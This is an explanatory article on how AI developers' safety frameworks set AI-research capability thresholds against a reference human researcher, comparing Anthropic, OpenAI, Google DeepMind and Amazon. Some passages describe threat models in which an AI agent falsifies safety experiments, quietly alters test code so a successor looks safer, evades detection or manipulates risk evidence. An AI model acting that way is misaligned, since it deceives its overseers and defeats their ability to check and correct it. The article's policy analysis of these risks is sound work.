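# Choosing the Human Researcher Against Whom AI Research Ability Is Judged

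## What a reference researcher is and why a threshold needs one

A reference researcher is the person, real or hypothetical, whom someone compares with an AI model when judging the model's ability to do AI research. The companies that build the most capable models have committed to tightening their precautions once a model can do, or greatly speed up, the work that produces its successors. They therefore need a way to recognise when a model has reached that point. Several have defined it by comparison with a new hire, an engineer some years into a career, or the entire research staff.

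### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

The undertakings appear in documents commonly called safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe them as corporate policies that outline how a company manages risk and justify why its practices keep the risk acceptable. They counted twelve companies with such a policy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, calls its policy the Preparedness Framework.

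Companies write these frameworks themselves, but lawmakers have begun to use them in regulation. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation. They also scored the twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%, and they found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do.

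A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards or a new argument that the model is safe. Anthropic describes this as an "if-then" commitment, meaning that if a model exceeds a certain level of ability, the company adopts stricter safeguards.

The consequences of crossing a threshold vary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases the model. At Critical, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release, and it promises to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* the first model it judged to be at Critical, in cybersecurity. The level names may not last, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging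 Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting the whole document.

Anthropic has moved away from fixed packages of safeguards and towards arguments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. For a model that automates AI research, its own plans include logging all critical AI development work and publishing risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. The industry recommendation is that a developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model would not make even users backed by a powerful state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

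### Why AI research is among the abilities covered

AI research does no direct harm, unlike the other abilities these frameworks cover, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. Anthropic includes it because faster AI progress could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. It also chose AI research because current systems are probably well suited to it and because it is easier to assess than research in other fields. OpenAI similarly says that if new abilities arrive fast enough, its existing oversight may fail to catch the risks that come with them, including the risk that people lose control of the system.

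Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, separate two kinds of danger. The first arises when AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks on a computer by themselves) do most of the research. Staff then understand less about how their own models were developed, and an agent with bad goals could falsify a safety experiment or plant faults in code. The second comes from speed, because governments and safety teams fall behind and a stolen model could keep improving after the theft. A developer might face the first danger without the second if its agents worked at roughly the pace people had managed before. Anyone choosing a reference researcher therefore has to know which of these dangers the threshold should catch.

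It is unclear how likely this speed is. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect at least some acceleration, but they list shortages of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work as factors that could reduce it. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that AI may never cross their threshold for rapid self-improvement.

### What the researchers do all week

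Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four kinds of work. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which means writing and debugging code and generating or collecting data. They run the experiments, sometimes across many machines at once. Then they analyse the results, which inform the next round of ideas. Clymer and colleagues add security engineering and building infrastructure.

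Developers usually employ both research scientists, who focus more on questions and interpretation, and research engineers, who focus more on code and machines, though many people do both. A scientist might start the week with a training method that helped on one test and hurt on another, pick the two or three experiments most likely to explain it, change the code, queue the runs, and spend Thursday and Friday debating the results with colleagues. An engineer might spend the same week keeping one large training run going, watching for signs of failure and using rules of thumb to correct problems. Skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing is called research taste, and it matters most in the first and last parts of the research cycle.

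AI already does some of this work. OpenAI said that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). This figure measures the agents' effort, not how much research output increased. OpenAI also announced that it had an "automated research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

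A threshold needs a reference researcher because tests of AI research ability cover some skills much more than others. Chan and colleagues point out that most existing tests cover software engineering, and few cover generating ideas or choosing among them. A model can therefore have an excellent coding score while its research taste is unknown, and the two skills have no common unit in which to add them up. A job roughly combines them, because whoever holds it has to choose, build, run and interpret experiments well enough to keep it. "Can do this person's job" therefore sets a level for all of the skills together, though that level is only as clear as the description of the person.

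### Two roles: replacement and uplift

A reference researcher can play either of two roles in a threshold, and the two are easy to confuse because the same job titles appear in both.

In a replacement threshold, the reference researcher is the person whose job the model must be able to do. An assessor imagines replacing that person with the model and asks whether the work would still get done. In an uplift threshold, the reference researcher keeps the job and uses the model. The assessor asks how much more the person produces with the model than without it, and the developer meets the threshold when the gain reaches a stated amount.

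Suppose that every researcher at a company works 40 hours a week: 5 choosing what to test, 20 writing and debugging code, 8 starting and watching runs, and 7 interpreting the results. A new model handles the code and the runs so reliably that researchers spend only 4 hours instructing it and checking its work, instead of 28 hours doing those tasks themselves. The model is bad at choosing what to test and interpreting results, so researchers still spend 12 hours on those. A week's work now takes 16 hours. If researchers fill the spare time with more work of the same mix, and the company has enough computing power for the extra experiments, each of them produces 2.5 times as much as before.

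This model easily passes an uplift threshold of doubled output. It fails a replacement threshold, even with the most junior researcher as the reference, because the remaining 12 hours of work would not get done if the company gave it the junior's job. Another model could pass the replacement threshold but fail the uplift threshold. At a company that already uses all its computing power on experiments its staff have planned, a model might do a junior's whole job unaided yet hardly increase the output of the human staff.

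Some thresholds mix the roles by using an amount of human labour to measure how much a model helps. At its High level for self-improvement, OpenAI compares a model's effect to giving each OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The researcher is the one whose output rises, and the imaginary assistant sets by how much. This is therefore an uplift threshold, although a reader could easily think the model must do the engineer's job. Clymer and colleagues similarly define the point at which agents automate "most" internal research as the point at which the company would lose more productivity by going without its agents than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers.

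### Five choices inside any reference

A job title leaves more undecided than it seems to. Whoever writes the threshold also has to decide the following points. The assessor will have to decide any the threshold doesn't cover, after the model is finished and a verdict is due.

- Seniority. An "entry-level researcher" and a "research scientist" at the top of the field differ mostly in how much of the choosing they do without guidance.
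- Whose employee. A new hire at a leading developer has probably survived a harder selection than a new hire elsewhere, and has more computing power to work with. Tying the reference to one company's staff also makes it hard for outsiders to check. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost wholly dependent on what companies choose to release.
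- What share of the job. "Fully automate" is a far stricter condition than "automate most of". Anthropic's October 2024 policy, which ETO's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* preserves in an archive of AI governance documents, specified a "remote-only" researcher, so that tasks needing physical presence would not count against the model.
- At what cost. A model that does a researcher's work for a hundred times the salary would change little, since nobody would run it at scale. Anthropic now requires the model to match its staff "within a factor of 5" on cost. If a day of human research costs $1,000, a model that needs $4,000 of computing for the same work would qualify and one that needs $10,000 would not.
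- Against which baseline year. The baseline year is the year whose tools and working practices define what researchers could do without the model.

The effect of the baseline year builds up over time. Researchers at AI companies already use AI, so "without the model" could mean without any AI help or with only the previous model. If three successive models each raise researchers' output by 30% over the one before, none comes near doubling it alone, but the third brings it to about 2.2 times its level in the year before the first appeared (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3). A developer that moved the baseline forward with each release could therefore go through a very large total change without ever recording that it had crossed the threshold.

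OpenAI guards against this by measuring its researchers against their own 2024 baseline. Both companies also use a fixed past baseline for weapons. OpenAI judges a model's help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic asks whether a project would have needed a rare specialist if the best AI models available were those of 2023. But as the baseline year recedes, fewer people remember how they worked then, and the comparison turns into guesswork.

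### The candidates

Five answers to the question of whom to name are in circulation.

An entry-level researcher is someone in their first research job, and Anthropic used this reference in its 2024 and 2025 policies. A mid-career engineer can take on substantial projects without close supervision, and is the hypothetical assistant in OpenAI's High level. The strongest staff are the few people whose judgement guides a company's research, and OpenAI's Critical level goes beyond them to a "superhuman" research scientist. The whole staff is all the research scientists and research engineers together, including how they divide work and correct one another, and Anthropic now asks whether its models could substitute for all of them.

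The remaining option is a pace threshold, which names no person. A developer meets it when AI progress runs faster than a stated baseline, whoever does the work. It differs from an uplift threshold because doubling what goes into research need not double what comes out. Readers of Anthropic's policy confused the two, and in April 2026 Anthropic (2026) had to clarify that by doubling the rate of progress it did not mean doubling the productivity of its researchers.

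A threshold can also be defined without reference to human researchers or the pace of progress. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI proposed on November 30, 2026 that future thresholds be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

When a threshold doesn't compare models to a person, the judgement may no longer be about a particular model. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared its pace threshold met because of what it expected from future models. In a document from the day before, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) concluded in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both judgements could be true.

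## The researchers named in developers' safety frameworks

Anthropic wrote its first threshold for AI research in October 2024 and had revised it four times by July 2026. It first compared AI with one new hire and later with its whole research staff, and for about five weeks in early 2026 its working test did not include a researcher for comparison. OpenAI described tasks rather than a researcher in 2023, then switched to a mid-career engineer in 2025. Google DeepMind chose a team, and Amazon referred to human researchers without specifying which ones.

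### Anthropic's entry-level researcher

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running without human help, but none for AI research. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not warrant stricter safeguards. It kept the ability as an early-warning sign and added a threshold for AI research that a model could meet in either of two ways.

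A model could meet it by being able to "fully automate" the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. It could also meet it by causing a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective compute. Anthropic counted acceleration as dramatic if effective compute grew as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. It estimated this as roughly a thousandfold increase.

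The entry-level wording specifies three of the five choices. The person is junior, works for Anthropic, and does a whole job except for work that must be done on site. Anthropic did not specify a cost, so a model that did the work for ten times a new hire's salary would have counted. It also did not specify a baseline year, although a new hire who already uses AI tools does different work from one who doesn't.

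The word "fully" makes the threshold much harder to meet than the job title suggests. Suppose a new hire spends nine-tenths of the week writing code and running experiments, and one-tenth working out with colleagues what a strange result means. On a literal reading, a model that does the coding and experiments perfectly but can't help interpret the strange result would not meet the threshold, even though it would immediately change how the company works.

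An appendix to the October 2024 policy added that Anthropic would assess the model "by performance on representative tasks". The appendix didn't say who would pick the tasks or how well the model had to do on them. Anthropic dropped the phrase in March 2025 without replacing it.

Anthropic planned to start with an easier test. It could rule out the threshold by showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take "a domain expert human 2-8 hours". This expert was a second reference person, whom Anthropic described by the time they needed rather than by their job. Once a model passed this checkpoint, Anthropic would begin testing for the full threshold, and it aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly so, by then.

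### The March 2025 split

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 security should prevent model theft by non-state attackers, and ASL-4 security should also prevent theft by state attackers.

In March 2025 Anthropic separated the two ways of meeting the research threshold and gave each a number. The entry-level researcher became AI R&D-4 and dramatic acceleration became AI R&D-5. The descriptions barely changed, but the safeguards did:

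| | October 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level researcher | At least ASL-3 security, with something stronger expected | ASL-3 security |
| Dramatic acceleration | At least ASL-3 security, with something stronger expected "especially" here | At least ASL-4 security, with something stronger possible |

In both versions, Anthropic also expected to write an affirmative case, an argument in which it would identify the main risks from models pursuing bad goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

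A dispute about these levels began in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's news article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, though it had promised in 2023 to do so by the time it reached ASL-3. An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The March 2025 changelog did record that Anthropic was dropping a related commitment, to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below. Anthropic's reason was that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Obsolete later added a clarification that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from Anthropic's website, discussed the change.

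Critics on online forums then turned to the research threshold. One pointed out that the October 2024 policy had included the entry-level researcher test in the next threshold, and that Anthropic now seemed to place the same test one level higher. The critic guessed that this was because a model that helps with biological weapons looked close and would trigger ASL-3 first, while a model that could replace a new hire looked further away.

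Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic but posts in a personal capacity, denied the charge that Anthropic had left ASL-4 undefined. He wrote that the company had specified its ASL-4 thresholds, which were AI R&D-4 and a similar threshold for weapons. The company had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before release and found that it was not ASL-4. One person who had repeated the charge apologised and withdrew it. Other readers found a mistake in Hubinger's reply too, because AI R&D-4 called for ASL-3 security and AI R&D-5 called for ASL-4.

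In Anthropic's policies, the number attached to the entry-level researcher went up, but the safeguards became slightly weaker, since Anthropic no longer wrote that it expected to need more than ASL-3. The complaint that Anthropic moved an existing threshold to a later tier of safeguards is therefore wrong about the entry-level researcher. It is right about acceleration, but there the later tier meant stronger safeguards.

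The critics' better point was that a later model able to do a new hire's entire job would have triggered no new security measures, only the affirmative case, because Anthropic had already put ASL-3 safeguards in place for Claude Opus 4 over weapons risks. One critic would have preferred to require ASL-3 at the checkpoint of 2-to-8-hour tasks, which models had by then roughly reached, so that Anthropic could practise applying its policy before it had an unlimited supply of automated staff.

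Anthropic gave a reason for thinking ASL-3 security was enough, though in answer to a different question. In May 2025 it excluded certain insiders from the people ASL-3 security must stop, and explained in the changelog that the danger at AI R&D-4 generally comes from sabotage by AI systems inside the company, not from theft. That reason depends on theft being the smaller danger, but a thief with a model that can do a new hire's job could run as many copies as the available computers allow.

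### From one new hire to the whole staff

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the entry-level researcher threshold, but admitted that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its policy, a complete rewrite that no longer included the entry-level researcher.

In version 3.0 Anthropic described a model that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, "the work of large, top-tier teams of human researchers". The threshold covered fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, though Anthropic planned to test only for AI research at first. Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed once a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", a working test that did not refer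 to a team.

Anthropic brought human researchers back as a comparison in version 3.1 of its framework, on April 2, 2026. It set two tests, and a model that met either would cross the threshold. The first requires that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute" for the "entire set" of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defined as within a factor of 5. Anthropic would consider the second met if AI progress ran at double the expected rate and automated research was a plausible cause.

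On its website, Anthropic called this change a minor update that did not significantly change the substance. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic also described the revision as mostly a clarification, but added that the new threshold involves "some substantive changes" to match the company's intent. The changelog's description is more accurate, because the threshold had gone from one test to two.

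The phrase "entire set" covers staff at every level of seniority, from the newest hire to the people who decide what the company works on, so a model must be able to do even the hardest job. If it could do the work of 95% of the staff but lacked the research taste of the few people who choose the main projects, it would not fully substitute for them all. It is less clear what Anthropic would conclude about a model that reached the same results another way, such as by running many more experiments to make up for poor taste.

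Anthropic set no baseline year for its staff either. The comparison is with the staff employed on the day of the assessment, using the tools they have then. If the company hires many more researchers or gives them better models, it makes the threshold harder to reach without changing the policy.

The baseline for the pace threshold also changed. In the 2024 and 2025 policies, and in version 3.0, Anthropic compared progress with the actual rate from 2018 to 2024. In version 3.1 it compared progress with the rate it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to AI research. Nobody can observe that rate, so Anthropic has to estimate it.

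Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, did not change the replacement threshold but made the pace threshold stricter. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could." Anthropic made the change after discussing what to do if AI sped up research while other factors slowed it down.

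A model that could replace every junior researcher at Anthropic but none of the senior ones would now not cross the threshold under the replacement test. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but it had not added one by version 3.4.

The consequences of crossing the threshold changed at the same time as the reference researcher, which a comparison of the thresholds' wording alone would not show. Anthropic calls a model that crosses the threshold "highly capable". If it is clearly ahead of its competitors with such a model, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic now only recommends to the whole industry some measures that it had presented as its own unilateral commitments, according to *Anthropic's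 RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

Anthropic describes people far more precisely in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons than in its research threshold. The weapons threshold concerns whether a model can stand in for a world-leading specialist. In footnotes, Anthropic gives hundreds as an example of how many such specialists there are, and describes the team that would use the model as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. Outsiders don't know what Anthropic's own researchers can do, but the research threshold has no such footnotes about them, perhaps because Anthropic assumes that it knows.

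### OpenAI's engineer and superhuman scientist

OpenAI's first framework, a beta version from 2023, had no reference researcher. In its model autonomy category, a model reached High if it could carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a production codebase, and if those tasks would be a significant step towards self-improvement. One way to reach Critical was to do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to get the same result with half the computing power.

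A discovery like that has an advantage over a job title, because an outsider with enough computing power could check it without agreeing on what a typical researcher can do. But it was only an example, and one discovery doesn't show that a model can keep making them.

In April 2025 OpenAI separated self-improvement from model autonomy and rewrote both levels. A model now reaches the High level if it adds as much to the work of OpenAI's researchers as a "highly performant" mid-career engineer would add by assisting each of them. OpenAI measures the gain against how those researchers worked in 2024.

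OpenAI specified some of the five choices. The assistant is mid-career and good at the job, the people being helped are OpenAI's researchers, and the baseline is 2024. OpenAI did not say how many years of experience "mid-career" means, whether the imagined engineer has worked at OpenAI before, or what the model may cost to run. No share of the job needs to be set, because this is an uplift threshold and the model can help in any way that adds up to the same effect.

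An assessor applying OpenAI's High threshold has to estimate how much the model adds to researchers' output and how much a good engineer would have added. No one has measured the second amount by giving every OpenAI researcher a personal engineer. It probably varies, since a researcher who spends most of the week debugging would gain a lot from an engineer, while one who is waiting for computing power would gain little. Because OpenAI chose an engineer rather than a scientist as the comparison, a model can reach High even if it is bad at choosing what to study.

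At the High level, OpenAI lists only security controls for self-improvement, while for cybersecurity it also lists safeguards against misuse and against models acting on bad goals.

OpenAI defines Critical as fully automated AI research and gives two indicators of it. The one it calls leading, because it would appear before progress sped up, is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generational improvement in models in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. In OpenAI's example, the step from its o1 model to o3 would shrink to four weeks, which implies that OpenAI puts the original step at about 20 weeks.

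OpenAI doesn't define "superhuman" further. It could mean better than the best scientist at OpenAI or better than any scientist anywhere, and it could refer to the quality of the work or its speed. On any of these readings, the model must surpass the person it is compared with, whereas Anthropic's threshold requires it to match the company's entire research staff. A model exactly as good as that staff, at a similar cost, would cross Anthropic's threshold. An equally good model at OpenAI might not count as superhuman, and OpenAI would then have to wait until the pace of progress showed that the model had reached Critical.

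OpenAI uses yet another reference in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal duties, including those under California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework has three tiers for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or shut down a model. A tier 2 model has about the same impact as a human expert working on long, difficult tasks, and a tier 3 model is superior to "the most expert humans" on most complex projects. Both tiers also require the model to be good at avoiding detection. The tiers cover complex work in general rather than AI research, and none of them mentions a mid-career engineer.

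This matters for enforcement because OpenAI names this document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under the California law. Anthropic also uses separate compliance documents for such laws. An outsider who wants to hold either company to its chosen reference researcher should check which document a regulator would use.

OpenAI's current rewrite of the Preparedness Framework could replace the mid-career engineer with something else.

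### Google DeepMind's team and Amazon's researchers

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the automation level when it can fully automate the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost. It reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development and progress is substantially faster than in the past.

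Google's automation level falls between the two references that Anthropic has used, since a team is larger than one new hire and smaller than the whole staff. But the word "any" is ambiguous. If it means every team, the model has to replace Google's strongest group, and the level is close to Anthropic's "entire set". If it means at least one team, a model could qualify, perhaps years earlier, by replacing a group that does fairly routine work. The cost condition is also stricter than Anthropic's. If a team costs $10 million a year, a model that does the same work for $40 million would be within Anthropic's factor of 5 but well outside Google's range.

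Amazon's February 2025 framework sets a threshold for a model that could replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks. Amazon doesn't specify how senior the researchers are, whom they work for, what the model may cost or which year to compare with. It specifies only the share of the work the model must do, and it includes deployment in that work, which Anthropic and Google don't. An assessor at Amazon would have to make the remaining choices when a model was ready, when the company has the most to gain from a lenient standard.

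### The thresholds compared

In this table, "open" means the developer left the choice to the assessor, and a dash means the choice doesn't apply. The table omits OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers because they are not specific to research.

| Developer and date | Kind of threshold | Reference researcher | Employer | Share of the work | Cost limit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024; Anthropic, March 2025 (as AI R&D-4) | Replacement | Entry-level researcher | Anthropic | All remote work | Open | Open |
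| Anthropic, October 2024; Anthropic, March 2025 (as AI R&D-5) | Pace | None | – | – | – | Early 2018 to early 2024 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pace | None in the working test; "large, top-tier teams" in the description | – | – | – | 2018 to 2024 |
| Anthropic, April 2026; Anthropic, July 2026 | Replacement | All research scientists and engineers | Anthropic | All | Within a factor of 5 | Open |
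| Anthropic, April 2026 | Pace | None | – | – | – | Expected rate without significant AI help |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Pace | None | – | – | – | As in April, plus the fastest sustained rate observed without significant AI help |
| OpenAI, 2023, High | Task-based | None | – | Significant steps towards self-improvement | Open | – |
| OpenAI, 2023, Critical (research part) | Task-based | None | – | All | Open | – |
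| OpenAI, April 2025, High | Uplift | Mid-career research engineer, as assistant to each researcher | OpenAI for the researchers; open for the assistant | – | Open | 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical (leading indicator) | Replacement | "Superhuman" research scientist | Open | All | Open | Open |
| OpenAI, April 2025, Critical (lagging indicator) | Pace | None | – | – | – | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | Replacement | Any team working on improving AI | Google | All | About equal | Open |
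| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | Pace | None | – | – | – | Past rates of progress |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Replacement | "Human researchers" | Open | All, including deployment | Open | Open |

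## Choosing whose work the model must be able to do

Developers write little in their frameworks about why they chose a new hire, an engineer or a whole staff as the standard for a model's research ability. The right choice depends on the danger, because a model could falsify a safety test with far less skill than it would need to make AI progress run out of control.

### What each level adds

Suppose that a new training method raises a model's scores in mathematics but lowers them in coding, and the company wants to know why.

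An entry-level researcher usually receives such a question after a colleague has narrowed it to a specific task, such as repeating the coding test with the old method, comparing the mistakes and reporting back by Friday. The new hire works alone for a few hours or days, fixes ordinary bugs, and asks for help when a result makes no sense. A mid-career engineer receives the full question, may work on it unsupervised for several weeks, and can find faults that no one has described. For example, the engineer might notice that somebody changed the scoring program between the two tests, so part of the measured drop in coding wasn't real.

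The strongest staff decide whether the question deserves several weeks of work. They might drop it because they expect another method to replace this one, and give the computers to that method instead. This judgment is called research taste, and a mistake in it wastes everyone's later work. The staff as a whole adds breadth. One person knows the training data, another knows the chips, and a third saw a similar drop two years ago and doubts the engineer's explanation. A model that replaces the whole staff must cover what each person knows and catch its own mistakes as well as colleagues catch one another's.

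A threshold at the entry level should be reached first, since it requires the least ability. By then staff would rely on the model for so much routine work that they could no longer read all of it, and a model with bad goals could do damage unnoticed. At the mid-career level, a model could run projects for weeks while the people around it lose track of the details. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who give up hands-on work may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. Theft of the model also matters more at this level, because the thief would get a system that could do the work of a whole engineering department.

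Once a model can do the work of the strongest staff, the main danger is that AI starts to speed up its own development. A threshold that covers the whole staff is reached last, and at that point a company could develop a dangerous system with only its leaders' cooperation. Chan and colleagues list this as a separate risk because a handful of people could then make the decisions with few checks on them.

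This order assumes that models acquire skills in the same sequence as people, which they may not. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 15 of them distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out. Most of those 15 expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Yet Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Picking the better of two ideas is a senior person's skill, at least in a simple form. A model might therefore rank ideas better than a new hire but debug worse, in which case "entry-level" would describe only its weakest skill.

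### Sabotage needs less skill than runaway progress

When Anthropic used the entry-level researcher as its standard, it named sabotage inside the company as the main danger at that level. This is reasonable, because an agent that writes a company's test code could change how a safety test counts failures and make the next model look safer than it is. The agent would need permission to edit the code, enough skill to make the change look ordinary, and colleagues too busy to check, but it would not need to know which research question matters most.

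But the job title is a loose measure of this ability. A model might be able to corrupt a test and still fail at a new hire's job because it can't explain odd results. Another might do the whole job well but have no access to anything important.

Anthropic now covers sabotage in a separate threshold that doesn't refer to a researcher. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate" capacity for acting on their own goals and for subterfuge. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and distort the evidence about their safety. Reliance and access depend on how a company uses a model, so a company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model wider permissions, with no new release to assess.

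If a developer still wants a human comparison for sabotage, a dishonest employee with the same access would be a closer match than a new hire, because the risk depends on how much that person could get past reviewers. The level of ability used for comparison should also fall as reviewing gets harder. Fortune reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that one of the main tools for checking models for misbehaviour was becoming less effective.

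Runaway progress probably takes more skill. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it intends its current research threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. It added that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

The argument that this process needs research taste comes mainly from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical forecast of AI progress. Once AI does all the coding, a company can write more experiments than it has computers to run, so further improvements in coding help less and less. More gains have to come from choosing better experiments. In the forecast, the fastest runaways usually occur when improvements in taste are enough by themselves to make each doubling of research speed quicker than the last. Taste improvements were enough in 38% of the simulations.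 With the forecasters' middle estimates, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

Nobody has observed any of this, and the forecasters say that many of their inputs are intuitive guesses. One of them adds that a runaway might need less taste than the forecast implies, because a company with an enormous supply of AI labour could move to research that needs many workers and few computers. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a forecast from METR, which measures AI abilities, treats taste and engineering as one skill. METR therefore offers it as a prediction of when AI will take over research, not of how fast progress will be afterwards. METR notes that progress could be faster than the model predicts if AI taste became superhuman.

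A developer has a fair reason to choose its best researchers as the reference if it is worried about runaway AI progress, though that reason depends on modelling. It has little reason to do so if its concern is sabotage.

### Milestones that use a company's best people

The AI Futures Project needed milestones for its forecast, and it separated them by skill rather than by seniority.

The first is the automated coder, which can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. A model qualifies if the project would go as fast with the model and no human coders as it would with its human coders and no AI. The model may use 5% of the project's computing power.

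The other is the superhuman AI researcher, which must also pass the coding test. A project using it would have to choose experiments as well as if all its researchers were as skilled as the best. The system may use 1% of the computing power to choose them, since people currently spend much less labour on choosing experiments than on coding. Despite its name, it only has to match the best person's taste, whereas OpenAI uses "superhuman" at its Critical level for a model that exceeds people.

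The forecasters' earlier version, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, required far more. A company had to be able to run 30 times as many agents as it had research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 engineers would need 6,000 agents doing the work of 180,000 copies of its best engineer. A model that only matched that engineer's skill and speed would not have qualified. The definition left out research taste, though two of the forecasters guessed that the first system to meet it would have at least the taste of a median researcher at a leading company.

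Developers' frameworks mostly don't specify speed or number of copies, so "can do the work of our best engineer" could mean one slow copy or many fast ones. An assessor should settle which is meant before testing anything.

One critic of the newer forecast thought it understated how much the best researchers contribute. The forecast adds up a weight for each researcher's taste, but the critic argued that the top few also set the direction for everyone else. If the critic is right, a model that replaced everyone except those few would change a company less than one would expect from the number of people replaced, and the further step of matching those few would matter more.

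The AI Futures Project has no milestone for junior researchers. This makes sense in a forecast of how fast AI will improve, since junior researchers' work does little to speed up progress. But it makes the milestones a poor template for a developer worried about sabotage, because a model could work throughout the company for years before it replaced the coding staff.

### Firing too early and firing too late

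A threshold based on a junior researcher's work will be crossed before research speeds up. If a company's experiments are already waiting for computers, a thousand more new hires would mostly add to the backlog. One researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that AI research might become automated and turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have done harm. False alarms also do lasting damage, since staff who have seen a threshold crossed with no visible effect will take the next one less seriously.

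Whether an early alarm is a mistake depends on what the developer has promised to do in response. For its entry-level threshold, Anthropic promised better protection against theft and an argument about the model's goals. A company can provide both while it continues to develop models, and both are more useful before AI research speeds up than after. If the promise were to halt development, using a junior researcher as the reference would be much harder to defend.

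A reference set at the best staff has the opposite problem, and OpenAI's Critical level has drawn the sharpest criticism. In May 2026, a critic argued that both indicators for that level come too late. A model that is a "superhuman" research scientist already does research better than the best people. The other indicator requires several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace. Six months at that pace would bring 30 months of progress, which the critic rounded up to about three years, and the critic doubted that the pace would stop rising at five times. If the critic is right, the halt OpenAI promises at Critical would come after the jump OpenAI wanted to prepare for.

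Anthropic gives another reason to distrust a late threshold, though it is discussing safeguards, not timing. When models can do the work of a top research team, they may also do much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments. Anthropic therefore recommends that assessors consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. So a whole-staff threshold is reached when the developer is least able to check its own risk assessment.

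OpenAI could answer that its High level is meant to give the early warning. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review by a critic of AI companies' safety practices, supports part of that answer. The reviewer thought that the mid-career assistant was "not too high" a bar, and that the research ability of models below it was not frightening. If so, the warning comes before any harm, and OpenAI can use the time between the two levels to prepare.

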